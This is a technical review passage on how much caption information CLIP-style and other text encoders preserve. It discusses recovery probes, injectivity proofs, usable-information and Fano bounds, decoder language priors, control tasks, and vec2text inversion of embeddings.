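Searches up to early December 2026 found no repeat of the recovery probe on newer encoders, including SigLIP 2, Long-CLIP (a version of CLIP adapted to longer captions) and dual encoders that use a large language model to process text. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a reconstruction loss, but they measured how well the model ranked captions, not how many captions T5 could reconstruct. The scores above therefore describe encoders available by 2023 and may not hold for current ones.

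Garg and Shani tested a classifier on the original SigLIP. It correctly identified the changed relation in about 10% of the five-sentence captions, slightly less often than for CLIP. For colours, its accuracy was about the same as that obtained from word counts. SigLIP's loss, unlike CLIP's, is computed separately for each image-caption pair, but this evidently didn't make spatial relations easier to identify. It is still unknown whether a trained decoder could recover them from SigLIP.

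Evidence on encoders built from language models is more indirect. Kieu, Do and colleagues (2026) compressed text and decoded it again as part of *Modaliff*, a system that generates text, images and audio. They reconstructed text better with encoders from Qwen3, a family of large language models, than with CLIP ViT-B/32. But their final design gives the decoder 32 vectors of 256 numbers for each text, 16 times as many numbers as a ViT-B/32 caption embedding. The comparison suggests that Qwen3's internal states keep more of the wording, but it does not show how much would survive in a single vector trained to match images.

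Some recent text-only encoders produce single vectors that are quite easy to reverse. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) applied vec2text to instructions rather than captions. In this method, a trained decoder guesses the text, embeds the guess and corrects it by comparing the two embeddings. It reproduced 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, compared with 14.8% and 11.1% from GTR-base, an older encoder based on T5. The repeated corrections give vec2text an advantage over the 2023 probe, so these percentages can't be compared directly with CLIP's. But recovery can vary about threefold between text encoders under the same attack, which is one more reason to run the probe on newer vision-language models before drawing conclusions about them.

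## What recovery accuracy measures

Kamath and colleagues describe the low exact-match scores as evidence of "information loss" in the text encoder. This could mean that the embedding does not determine the caption, that a particular decoder cannot recover the caption from it, or that CLIP does not use the information when it compares the caption with an image. A recovery score is direct evidence only about the second.

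Recovery accuracy depends on the decoder as well as the embeddings, so T5 can score low even if every caption has a unique embedding. Anyone with a copy of CLIP's text encoder could embed every caption in CompPrompts, store the vectors alongside the captions, and then identify a caption by finding its embedding in the list. If no two captions share a vector, this method gets every caption right, including the large majority that T5 failed to reproduce from ViT-B/32's embeddings. T5's task is harder because it has to generate the caption without a list of candidates.

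### Distinct captions and distinct vectors

In Shannon's information theory, the entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to identify a caption X. The conditional entropy H(X | Z) is the number still needed once the embedding Z is available, and the difference is the mutual information:

$$
I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X\mid Z)
$$

If every caption has its own vector, then H(X | Z) is zero and the embedding contains all the information in the caption. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument about BERT, a text-only language model. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, and a one-to-one mapping loses none because it can be reversed, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how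 easily a probe can extract information rather than how much the vectors contain.

Some encoders do lose information by this strict standard. Averaging word vectors gives "a crab pushing a goat" and "a goat pushing a crab" the same embedding, so no decoder could tell them apart. CLIP loses capitalization because its software lowercases the caption first. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, found that upper-case and lower-case versions of a query gave identical image rankings in most of the CLIP-type models they tested. But word order does reach CLIP's transformer, so the two captions would share an embedding only if the network happened to discard the difference in order.

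### Does the injectivity theorem cover CLIP?

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that causal language models almost surely have this property: with probability one, no two prompts give the same state at the last token. For two prompts s and s′, the proof considers the squared distance between their last-token states r as a function of the model's weights θ:

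$$
h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2
$$

The components of a transformer are smooth enough that h is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where randomly drawn weights fall with probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so h is not zero everywhere. They then show that gradient descent cannot concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights on a set of measure zero. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all of them at once.

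They also looked for collisions in existing models and found none. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each, which gave 343 billion pairs per model.

The theorem covers only part of CLIP's text encoder. The encoder is causal and uses the state at the last token, as the theorem requires. It then multiplies that state by a square matrix, which keeps different vectors different unless the matrix is singular, and a randomly initialised matrix almost never is. The theorem does not cover the last step, scaling to length 1, which merges any two vectors that point in the same direction. The same kind of proof would probably rule out merging two captions this way, since they share a direction only if the weights satisfy another analytic equation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text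 Optimization* (2026) sketches a comparable extension, from last-token states to a language model's output probabilities.

CLIP's training also differs from what the proof assumes, which is next-token prediction with plain gradient descent. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to optimizers such as Adam, but not to hard limits on parameters or low-precision updates. CLIP puts a hard limit on 1/τ, but this is probably harmless because the temperature isn't used to compute the caption vector. The theorem doesn't apply to RoBERTa-CLIP and Sentence-BERT because they are not causal.

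The proofs also treat weights and states as real numbers, but computers round them. Von Strauss tested Llama-3 and Qwen language models and found no collisions at full precision or with internal states rounded to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits. The tests did not include CLIP, but it would be surprising if two ordinary captions shared a CLIP vector at 16 or 32 bits. The embedding therefore very likely determines the caption, except for what the software removes before encoding it.

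### Distinct vectors can still be hard to decode

Injectivity guarantees that one correct answer exists, but computing it is hard, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, using an algorithm that needs the network's state at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until one gives the observed state, then moves on to the second. A CLIP embedding corresponds only to the state at the last position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from that state alone to future work.

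Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to recover text from embeddings. As in the recovery probe, the encoder stayed frozen and the decoder received one vector per text. Given vectors from a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the decoder identified 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token texts and 5.3% in 512-token texts. Even small networks with random weights gave 4.7% at 512 tokens. A frozen autoencoder in the same test gave up to 77%, so the method can work when the vector is suitable. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in a larger Llama model, so the low figures are most likely due to the difficulty of decoding, and a stronger decoder might raise them.

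Badger therefore calls a model invertible only if someone can find a way to reconstruct its inputs within a fixed computing budget of about a day on one H100, a data-centre chip. CLIP's text encoder "loses" word order in a similar sense, in that T5 did not learn to recover it with the training it received.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define this idea exactly in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, it contains all the information in the original because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader without that power.

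They describe the reader as a family 𝒱 of models that can predict X either with or without the side information Z. For the recovery probe, 𝒱 could be every function that T5-large and its added linear layer can compute with some setting of their weights. The usable information is

$$
I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to X) = H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid Z)
$$

where

$$
H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid\varnothing) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](X)\right],\qquad
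H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid Z) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[Z](X)\right]
$$

The symbol ∅ means that the model receives no embedding, and "inf" gives the lowest average loss that any model in the family can reach. The formula thus subtracts whatever the decoder could have predicted without the embedding. Xu and colleagues require that every model in the family be able to ignore Z, so the result is never negative. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

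Suppose a decoder has written "a man riding a" and the embedding raises the probability of "horse" from 0.4 to 0.8. The loss on that word falls from 1.32 to 0.32 bits, so the embedding has contributed 1 bit. If the decoder has instead written "a crab pushing a" and the embedding raises the probability of "goat" from 1 in 1,024 to 0.5, the loss falls from 10 bits to 1, a contribution of 9 bits. Exact match is still higher for "horse", because it measures only how often the decoder gets the word right and does not subtract what the decoder would have guessed without the embedding. The random noun pairs in CompPrompts reduce this problem, but correcting for it fully requires measuring the decoder's prior separately.

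Unlike Shannon information, usable information depends on direction and can increase with processing. Computing a vector from a caption takes one pass through CLIP, while computing the caption from the vector is much harder. Decryption is an example of processing that increases usable information. Similarly, if another network rearranged CLIP's embeddings into a form that suited T5 better, recovery could improve even though the vectors would contain nothing new about the captions.

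Recovery accuracy also depends on the decoder family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a strongly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information with a property but little usable information about it. T5 can undo some nonlinear encodings. CLIP only takes the dot product of the text embedding with an image vector, which makes it a much weaker decoder, closer to a linear probe. T5 may therefore recover details that CLIP cannot use in matching.

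Conversely, a detail can affect the matching whether or not a decoder would reproduce it correctly. Tran and Rossetto ranked about a million video frames for each of 190 queries, then changed the queries slightly and ranked the frames again. Adding a full stop changed the results, although it does not describe anything in the frames.

### Cross-entropy as a lower bound

Although the decoder is limited, its loss gives a guarantee about the embedding. Let p(x | z) be the true probability of a caption given its embedding and q(x | z) the decoder's estimate. The decoder's average loss, or cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

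$$
\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(X\mid Z)\right] = H(X\mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(X\mid Z)}{q(X\mid Z)}\right]
$$

The last term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits that result from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(X | Z). Substituting this into the definition of mutual information gives

$$
I(X;Z) \ge H(X) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(X\mid Z)\right]
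$$

Pimentel and colleagues derive this bound for probes that predict a property of a word. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) derives it for decoders that reconstruct their input, under the name "the Barber-Agakov bound".

If a decoder recovers everything in the caption "an orange cat and a brown dog" except which animal comes first, and gives the two orders equal probability, its loss is 1 bit (the 0.69 calculated earlier with natural logarithms). If the caption came from a set with 20 bits of entropy, the embedding must contain at least 19 of those bits.

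If all captions have distinct vectors, then H(X | Z) is zero and the whole loss is KL divergence. Any information missing from the reconstruction is then still in the vector, and the decoder has failed to extract it. A better decoder tightens the bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex.

The bound depends on H(X), which is unknown for captions from the web. A researcher can replace H(X) with the loss of a decoder that receives no embedding, which turns the formula into an estimate of usable information. But if that decoder is a weak language model, its loss overestimates H(X), so the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information.

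The other problem is that the gap between the bound and the true value can differ between encoders. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, but the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages. The researchers attribute this to finite training data. In response, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a version of mutual information that takes the amount of training data into account. Sentence-BERT's lead over CLIP in the recovery probe may likewise be partly because T5 learns to decode its vectors more easily.

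### What an exact-match score guarantees

An exact-match score gives a much looser guarantee than the loss does. To calculate that guarantee, suppose a caption combines two animals and two colours, each from a list of 32. That allows about a million captions, and if they are equally likely, identifying one takes 19.9 bits. ViT-B/32 scored 17.8% on captions of this type.

Fano's inequality connects an error rate to information. In the form that Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, present, with X̂ for the decoder's output, Pₑ for its error rate and M for the number of captions, it is

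$$
H(X\mid \hat X) \le H_2(P_e) + P_e\log_2(M-1)
$$

where

$$
H_2(P_e) = -P_e\log_2 P_e-(1-P_e)\log_2(1-P_e)
$$

Someone who sees the output and wants to find the true caption can first ask whether the output is correct, which takes at most H₂(Pₑ) bits on average. If it is wrong, they have to find the right caption among the other M − 1.

With an error rate of 82.2%, the first term is 0.7 bits and the second is 16.4, so up to 17.1 of the 19.9 bits may be missing. The output therefore provides at least 2.87 bits (calculated before rounding). The embedding contains at least as much, since it was the decoder's only source of information about this particular caption.

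The true figure equals this minimum only if, after an error, every other caption is equally likely to be the correct one. Wrong outputs are usually close to the correct caption, so the true figure is usually higher. The table shows that the score is only loosely related to the amount of information.

| Hypothetical decoder, one million captions | Exact match (%) | Information in its output (bits of 19.9) |
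|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs bear no relation to the caption | 17.8 | 2.9 |
| After an error, the caption is always one of ten near-misses | 17.8 | At least 16.5 |
| All words right, the two nouns swapped half the time | 50 | 18.9 |
| All words right, the two nouns always swapped | 0 | 19.9 |

The decoder that swaps the nouns half the time leaves two equally likely candidates for each caption, so exactly 1 bit is missing. Fano's inequality would guarantee only 9.0 bits for a score of 50%. The decoder that always swaps the nouns scores zero, but anyone who knew this could recover every caption by swapping them back.

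Scarlett and Cevher also give a version of the bound for approximate recovery, which counts an output as correct if it is close enough to the original. If either order of the nouns counts as correct, the decoder in the third row makes no errors, each output is compatible with two captions, and the bound gives the full 18.9 bits. This is a good reason to publish an any-order score next to exact match, as Kerscher and Eger did.

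Counting bits also has a weakness, because it treats all bits as equally important. Only 1 of about 20 bits separates "a cat chasing a dog" from "a dog chasing a cat", but it may be the only one that matters in a study of binding. A reconstruction without that bit could still get a high total, whereas exact match would count it as a failure.

### Long captions and very short ones

The exact-match rate falls as captions get longer, even if the decoder is equally accurate on every token. If each token has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect caption is 77% for 5 tokens (0.95⁵) and 54% for 12 (0.95¹²).

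The more complex captions in CompPrompts are also longer. Kamath and colleagues found that scores fell by 49% on average from one object to two, and by 35% from one attribute to two, but both comparisons mix length with complexity. The table roughly separates the two by giving the constant accuracy per word that would produce each ViT-L/14 score, based on the length of the example caption.

| Example caption | Words | Exact match (%) | Implied accuracy per word (%) |
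|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 2 | 33.0 | 57 |
| an orange cat | 3 | 81.8 | 94 |
| a cat yawning | 3 | 71.6 | 89 |
| an orange cat yawning | 4 | 62.6 | 89 |
| a cat and a dog | 5 | 48.4 | 86 |
| a cat chasing a dog | 5 | 37.2 | 82 |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 7 | 23.6 | 81 |
| a cat yawning and a dog stretching | 7 | 4.8 | 65 |

Adding "orange" to "a cat yawning" lowers the score by 9 points while the implied accuracy per word stays the same, so length alone could account for the drop. Length cannot explain the last two rows, where the scores differ almost fivefold for captions of equal length. The per-word calculation is crude because "a" and "and" are far easier to predict than an animal or a colour, so comparing captions of equal length is safer.

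The first row is the strangest because the decoder reproduces "an orange cat" far more often than "a cat", even though it has to identify the colour as well as the animal. All five encoders show this pattern, and for some it is extreme. NegCLIP, for example, scores 2.3% on captions like "a cat" and 52.8% on those like "a cat and a dog".

Kamath and colleagues found that the decoder's errors tend to add detail, such as turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". The embedding evidently conveyed the tarantula. The decoder was trained on web captions, which are rarely two words long, so it probably favors longer captions. If so, the low score on the simplest captions is due more to this bias than to information missing from the embedding. The effect on the overall averages is small because "a cat" is one of 24 caption types. Raising NegCLIP's score on it to 50% would add about two points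 to the model's average.

### Near-misses and softer measures

Exact match also counts harmless changes, such as "sofa" for "couch", as failures. From CLIP's embeddings, the decoder tended to turn "three shrimps" into "three of shrimp", which is ungrammatical but has the right animal and number. Sentence-BERT's errors were often worse, such as when "three gardeners" became "three gardeners and a third man". Both outputs score zero, so Sentence-BERT's higher exact match score doesn't mean its failed reconstructions are closer to the original.

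The usual alternatives give partial credit. BLEU measures what share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the original, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. (It also has a penalty for outputs that are too short.) BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other sentence, judging similarity by vectors from a language model. Kamath and colleagues consider both too lenient. In one of their examples, the original is "a reporter on top of a penguin" and the output is "a penguin on top of a hill". The shares are

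$$
\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.49
$$

so the output gets almost half marks, mostly for "on top of a". In the other example, "two rabbits and three shrimps" became "four of the shrimps and a rabbit". Both numbers are wrong, but BERTScore gives it 0.91 out of 1.

BLEU can also be too harsh. For the original "an orange cat and a brown dog", the output "an orange dog and a brown cat" scores zero without smoothing because it shares no run of four words with the original. The harmless reordering "a brown dog and an orange cat" also scores zero, for the same reason. BLEU therefore doesn't distinguish a correct paraphrase from the error that matters most here, while the output with the reporter on the penguin scores 48 out of 100.

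Exact match and BLEU rank the five encoders in the same order. The average BLEU scores are 33.3 for ViT-B/32, 46.0 for ViT-L/14, 50.2 for NegCLIP, 52.0 for RoBERTa-CLIP and 56.7 for Sentence-BERT. However, the size of the gaps between encoders depends on the measure. Sentence-BERT's exact match is more than three times that of ViT-B/32, but its BLEU score is only 1.7 times as high.

Kerscher and Eger provide some independent support for exact match. Across their nine text-only encoders, it predicted performance on standard language tasks better than BLEU and MoverScore, a BERT-based measure that allows for paraphrase. But nine encoders are a small sample, and Sentence-BERT did not fit the pattern.

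## What the decoder contributes: language priors, capacity and training data

When a decoder writes "a dog chasing a cat" for the caption "a cat chasing a dog", the embedding may have lost the word order, or it may have kept the order too weakly to outweigh what the decoder had already learned about dogs and cats. Kamath and colleagues raise the second possibility, with the same example, as a limitation of their probe. Both cases fail exact match, so the decoder's contribution has to be measured separately.

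### Prior times evidence

The decoder prior p(x) is the probability the decoder gives a caption x before it receives any embedding. Bayes' rule describes how an embedding z should change the odds between two candidate captions:

$$
\frac{p(x_1\mid z)}{p(x_2\mid z)} = \frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}\times\frac{p(z\mid x_1)}{p(z\mid x_2)}
$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is the evidence, which measures how much better the embedding fits one caption than the other. If every caption has its own vector, this evidence is in principle overwhelming, because only one of the two captions could have produced z. But T5 has to learn from examples which vectors go with which captions, so in practice the second factor is only as strong as what T5 has learned.

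Suppose the prior favours "a dog chasing a cat" by 9 to 1, and the evidence from the embedding favours the true caption, "a cat chasing a dog", by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 4 for the wrong caption, a probability of 69%. Beam search returns the more probable sentence, so the decoder outputs the wrong caption and scores zero, even though the embedding raised the probability of the true one from 10% to 31%.

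If dogs do the chasing in nine out of ten training captions about dogs and cats, the decoder will be right most often in training if it makes the dog the chaser. This becomes a poor strategy only when the test captions follow a different pattern. Kamath and colleagues attribute such biases to T5's pretraining, but training for four epochs on about 2.7 million web captions probably shapes the decoder's prior over captions at least as much.

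### Likely and unlikely captions

Now suppose the embedding contains no information about the order. With a 9 to 1 prior in favor of the dog chasing the cat, the decoder always puts the dog first. It therefore scores 90% on test captions that follow the training pattern, 50% if both orders are equally common, and 0% if the cat is chasing the dog in every caption.

The random noun pairs in CompPrompts remove most of the score inflation that familiar captions would cause, but they do little to stop the decoder's prior from lowering scores. About half the captions still go against whatever preference the decoder has, and for those the evidence in the embedding has to outweigh the prior. The preference is probably slight for "a crab lifting a rhino" and stronger for "a poet chasing a rabbit", two examples from Kamath and colleagues.

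Random pairing also makes the combination of nouns improbable. The decoder turned "a reporter on top of a penguin" into "a penguin on top of a hill", replacing a rare ending with a common one, which is what a strong language prior would produce.

The decoder's prior affects how to interpret the word-order errors. CLIP ViT-B/32's error rate near 50% is consistent with vectors that contain no information about order. But the rate would be the same if the vectors contained 4 to 1 evidence for the correct order and the decoder had a 9 to 1 prior for the wrong order in half the test captions. A balanced test set cancels the decoder's preference only when there is no evidence for that preference to override.

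But the language prior can't explain every reversal. Given Sentence-BERT's embedding of "a dentist after examining an ape", the decoder wrote "an ape after examining a dentist", even though any reasonable prior would make the dentist the more likely examiner.

### Does a shared prior make the comparison fair?

Kamath and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair because the method is the same for every encoder. It would be fair if the prior lowered every encoder's accuracy by the same amount. The table shows a test of this with four hypothetical encoders, on captions for which both word orders are equally common. Evidence that favors one order by 4 to 1 is right 80% of the time, and evidence that favors it by 20 to 1 is right about 95% of the time.

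| Evidence about word order in the embedding | Correct order, decoder without a preference (%) | Correct order, decoder with a 9 to 1 preference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| 4 to 1 for every caption | 80 | 50 |
| 20 to 1 for half the captions, none for the rest | 73 | 73 |
| 20 to 1 for every caption | 95 | 95 |

The prior removes all the order information from the second encoder's reconstructions but doesn't affect the fourth's. It also changes the ranking, since the second encoder scores higher than the third with a neutral decoder but lower with a biased one. A shared prior therefore tends to exaggerate the gap between weak and strong encoders, and it can reverse the ranking of two encoders that differ in how they spread their evidence. The reply also applies only to comparisons, so it doesn't support an absolute claim, such as that CLIP's vectors lose spatial relations.

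The published scores do contain a partial check. If one encoder does well on a type of caption, T5 must be able to write captions of that type, and the low scores of the others need a different explanation. These are exact-match percentages for captions with negations or counts:

| Example caption | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | NegCLIP | RoBERTa-CLIP | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
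| a cat that is not yawning | 6.8 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 58.4 | 19.4 |
| two orange cats | 15.0 | 14.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 56.6 |
| two cats and four dogs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

T5 can evidently write "a cat that is not yawning" when the vector contains enough evidence for it, so CLIP is at least partly responsible for its low score on negation. CLIP's vectors may still hold weaker evidence that the decoder's prior outweighs. In the last row, every encoder does poorly. The T5 autoencoder's average of 92.9% doesn't help identify the cause, because it excludes captions with counts and negations. Kamath and colleagues suggest that these captions do badly because counts and negations are rare in image captions. The decoder was also trained on image captions, so this could explain a failure of either the encoder or the decoder.

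### Taking the embedding away

The most direct way to measure what a decoder can do by itself is to withhold the embedding. Researchers can replace it with zeros, substitute the embedding of a different item, or train a second decoder that never receives embeddings. The last option gives the cleanest measurement, because a vector of zeros is unlike any embedding the first decoder was trained on and may degrade its output.

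Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, tried all three on image embeddings. Their decoder receives the embedding of an image and a written question, and has to answer without the image. It consists of a small adapter and Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million parameters, and they trained a fresh copy for each embedding model on roughly 737,000 conversations about images. The test has 900 questions about photographs, text in scenes, and documents. For one embedding model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, the results out of 100 were:

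| What the decoder received besides the question | Score |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the right image | 32.92 |
| Embedding of another image | 21.13 |
| Zeros | 20.25 |
| Nothing, after training without embeddings | 21.96 |

Almost two thirds of the score requires no information about the image. For example, some of the questions ask whether an object is present, and a decoder can often guess the answer. The embedding does contribute, since the score is higher with the right image than with the wrong one, and the 95% interval for that gap is 9.1 to 14.5 points. The interval reflects only the choice of questions and not variation between training runs, because each decoder was trained only once.

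Subtracting the score a decoder gets with no embedding widens the relative gap between encoders. CLIP ViT-L/14's image embeddings scored 28.25, or 86% of the score for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B. Subtracting the no-embedding baseline of 21.96 leaves 6.3 points for CLIP and 11.0 for Qwen, which reduces CLIP's share to 57%.

On CompPrompts, the same controls would score almost zero on exact match, since a decoder given the wrong embedding would write the wrong caption. This would confirm that the exact-match scores depend on the embeddings, but it would give little evidence of whether the decoder favors one order of the same words over another.

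### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang caution that a high-capacity probe can learn a task by itself, using the representation only to recognise its input. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

To measure the skill, they invented control tasks. If the real task is to name each word's part of speech, the control task gives every distinct word a random tag and keeps it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. The tags follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to memorise them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

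$$
\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}
$$

Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks on part-of-speech tagging, at similar accuracy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's summary of the work, notes that complex probes can memorise many arbitrary labels.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that success on random tags is due only to the probe. The paper applied the method to a probe that prompts a language model, and the probe reached 74.48% on the random tags, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This gave it the lowest selectivity in the comparison, although the study's other tests had made it look like the most selective probe. The objection seems right, because a representation that identifies the word already supplies most of what is needed to look up its tag.

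Control tasks don't transfer directly to caption recovery. A tagging probe can memorise the tag for "dog" because the word appears again in the test set, but none of the CompPrompts captions occur in the decoder's training data. T5 can instead draw on its knowledge of which captions are typical, so a useful control has to target that knowledge.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to design a control that tests for a specific alternative explanation. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it into the model. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better than their shuffled counterparts,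 so they had learned something beyond position. An equivalent control for captions would keep the words fixed and vary only their order.

### Scoring both word orders

An autoregressive decoder can assign a probability to any caption, including one it would never write. A researcher can therefore give it the embedding of "a cat chasing a dog", ask for the probability of both word orders, and subtract what the decoder expected anyway:

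$$
S(x,z) = \log_2 q(x\mid z) - \log_2 q(x\mid\varnothing)
$$

Here q(x | ∅) comes from a decoder trained on the same captions without embeddings. In the example, the true caption rises from 10% to 31%, a gain of 1.62 bits, and the reversed caption falls from 90% to 69%, a loss of 0.38 bits. The true caption now wins by 2 bits, which is exactly the 4 to 1 evidence. (Averaged over the true captions, S is the usable information.)

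The weak spot is q(x | ∅), which is hard to estimate for strange captions. Using both embeddings avoids it. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two captions and z₁ and z₂ their embeddings, and compute

$$
D = \log_2\frac{q(x_1\mid z_1)}{q(x_2\mid z_1)} - \log_2\frac{q(x_1\mid z_2)}{q(x_2\mid z_2)}
$$

The prior odds appear in both terms and cancel. If the embedding of "a dog chasing a cat" also favours its own caption by 4 to 1, the decoder gives that caption odds of 36 to 1, or 97%. The decoder therefore outputs "a dog chasing a cat" for both embeddings, so exact match shows no sensitivity to word order. But the probability of that sentence rises from 69% to 97%, and D is 4 bits.

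If the embeddings gave T5 no information about order, D would be positive for about half the pairs. A clearly higher share for CLIP ViT-B/32 would mean that its vectors contain order information that the prior has masked. The published exact-match scores aren't enough to test this, but anyone with the trained decoders could do so without further training.

### Decoders that describe a model's activations

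Controls of this kind overturned the usual interpretation in one case from research on language models. Several methods use one language model, the verbalizer, to answer questions about the internal activations of another, the target. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared two such methods with a baseline that received only the text the target had read.

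On six sets of factual questions, the baseline built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% accuracy. Of the two verbalizers, LIT also averaged 64% and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B instead, the baseline beat both. The verbalizers' success on these questions is therefore not evidence that they learned anything from the activations beyond the input text.

A caption decoder is meant to recover the input text, so this first result isn't a criticism of the recovery probe. The next experiments are closer to the problem with cats and dogs. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues fine-tuned the target on facts about invented people and asked the verbalizer about them. When the names and facts were entirely made up, both methods scored zero on all six attributes. In another version, the names suggested a background but the facts had been shuffled among the people, and the verbalizers' answers matched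 the stereotype more often than they matched what the target had learned.

They also did the reverse, teaching the fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The verbalizers gave the "right" answer 12% to 50% of the time, although the target's activations could not have contained it. Lucky guesses account for some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes got several attempts per question. Even so, the experiments suggest that a decoder can produce specific, fluent and correct answers from its own knowledge.

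### Decoder size, fine-tuning and training data

A decoder may also miss information because it is too small or has had too little training. Li, Yang and colleagues varied both. Increasing the decoder from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters raised scores on their development questions by only about 2 points.

Training made far more difference. In an earlier set of experiments, they scored 57.01 when they updated all of the decoder's weights, and 37.96 with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small number of added weights. They also varied the number of distinct training conversations while keeping the number of updates the same:

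| Distinct training conversations | Score |
|---|---|
| 25,000 | 30.68 |
| 50,000 | 39.90 |
| 100,000 | 46.66 |
| 200,000 | 48.17 |
| All 738,000 | 57.01 |

These scores come from a different set of questions than the 32.92 above, so they can be compared only with each other. The embeddings were identical throughout. The score was still rising at the largest size, so 57.01 may understate what a decoder could get from the embeddings.

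A curve like this for the recovery probe would help explain the gap between CLIP ViT-B/32 and Sentence-BERT. If exact match were still climbing at 2.7 million captions for CLIP but had levelled off for Sentence-BERT, part of the gap would be due to T5 learning to decode CLIP's embeddings more slowly. The kind of caption probably matters as much as the number. Training on a few hundred thousand captions with two counted groups of animals might improve recovery of "two cats and four dogs" more than training on millions of ordinary ones.

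### Correcting the first guess

The recovery probe's decoder generates a caption once and can't check it against the embedding. Vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), checks and corrects its output. A T5-based network first guesses the text from the target embedding e, and the text encoder embeds that guess as ê. A second T5-based network, the corrector, then uses e, ê, their difference e − ê and the guessed text to produce a better guess. The embedding and correction steps repeat a set number of times.

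This procedure counteracts the language prior. If the caption was "a cat chasing a dog" and the first guess is "a dog chasing a cat", the guess may be good English, but its embedding will not match the target. The difference between the two embeddings gives the corrector a second piece of evidence about the detail that the first network got wrong.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats the main experiment with the published weights. The encoder is GTR-base, a text-only model for search, and the texts are 32 tokens long.

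| Decoding method | Exact match, original (%) | Exact match, repeated (%) | BLEU, original | BLEU, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 31.4 |
| 1 correction | 0.0 | 1.0 | 50.7 | 49.4 |
| 20 corrections | 40.2 | 58.2 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| 50 corrections | 40.6 | 59.1 | 85.4 | 84.6 |
| 50 corrections, several candidates kept at each step | 92.0 | 94.0 | 97.3 | 98.5 |

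The same embeddings give an exact-match rate of 0% or 92%, depending on the decoder. The first guess, the step most like the recovery probe, gets about two thirds of the tokens right but never a whole text. A one-pass exact-match score can therefore be zero even when the embedding determines nearly every word. CLIP's captions are much shorter than 32 tokens, which makes a perfect first guess easier, and CLIP may respond differently to correction. Even so, the result makes it risky to use a one-pass score to measure how much information an embedding has lost.

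Vec2text has to run the text encoder at every step, so its corrected score, unlike the recovery probe, measures what someone with both the vector and the encoder can recover. Someone with only the vector and a trained decoder is limited to the first guess.

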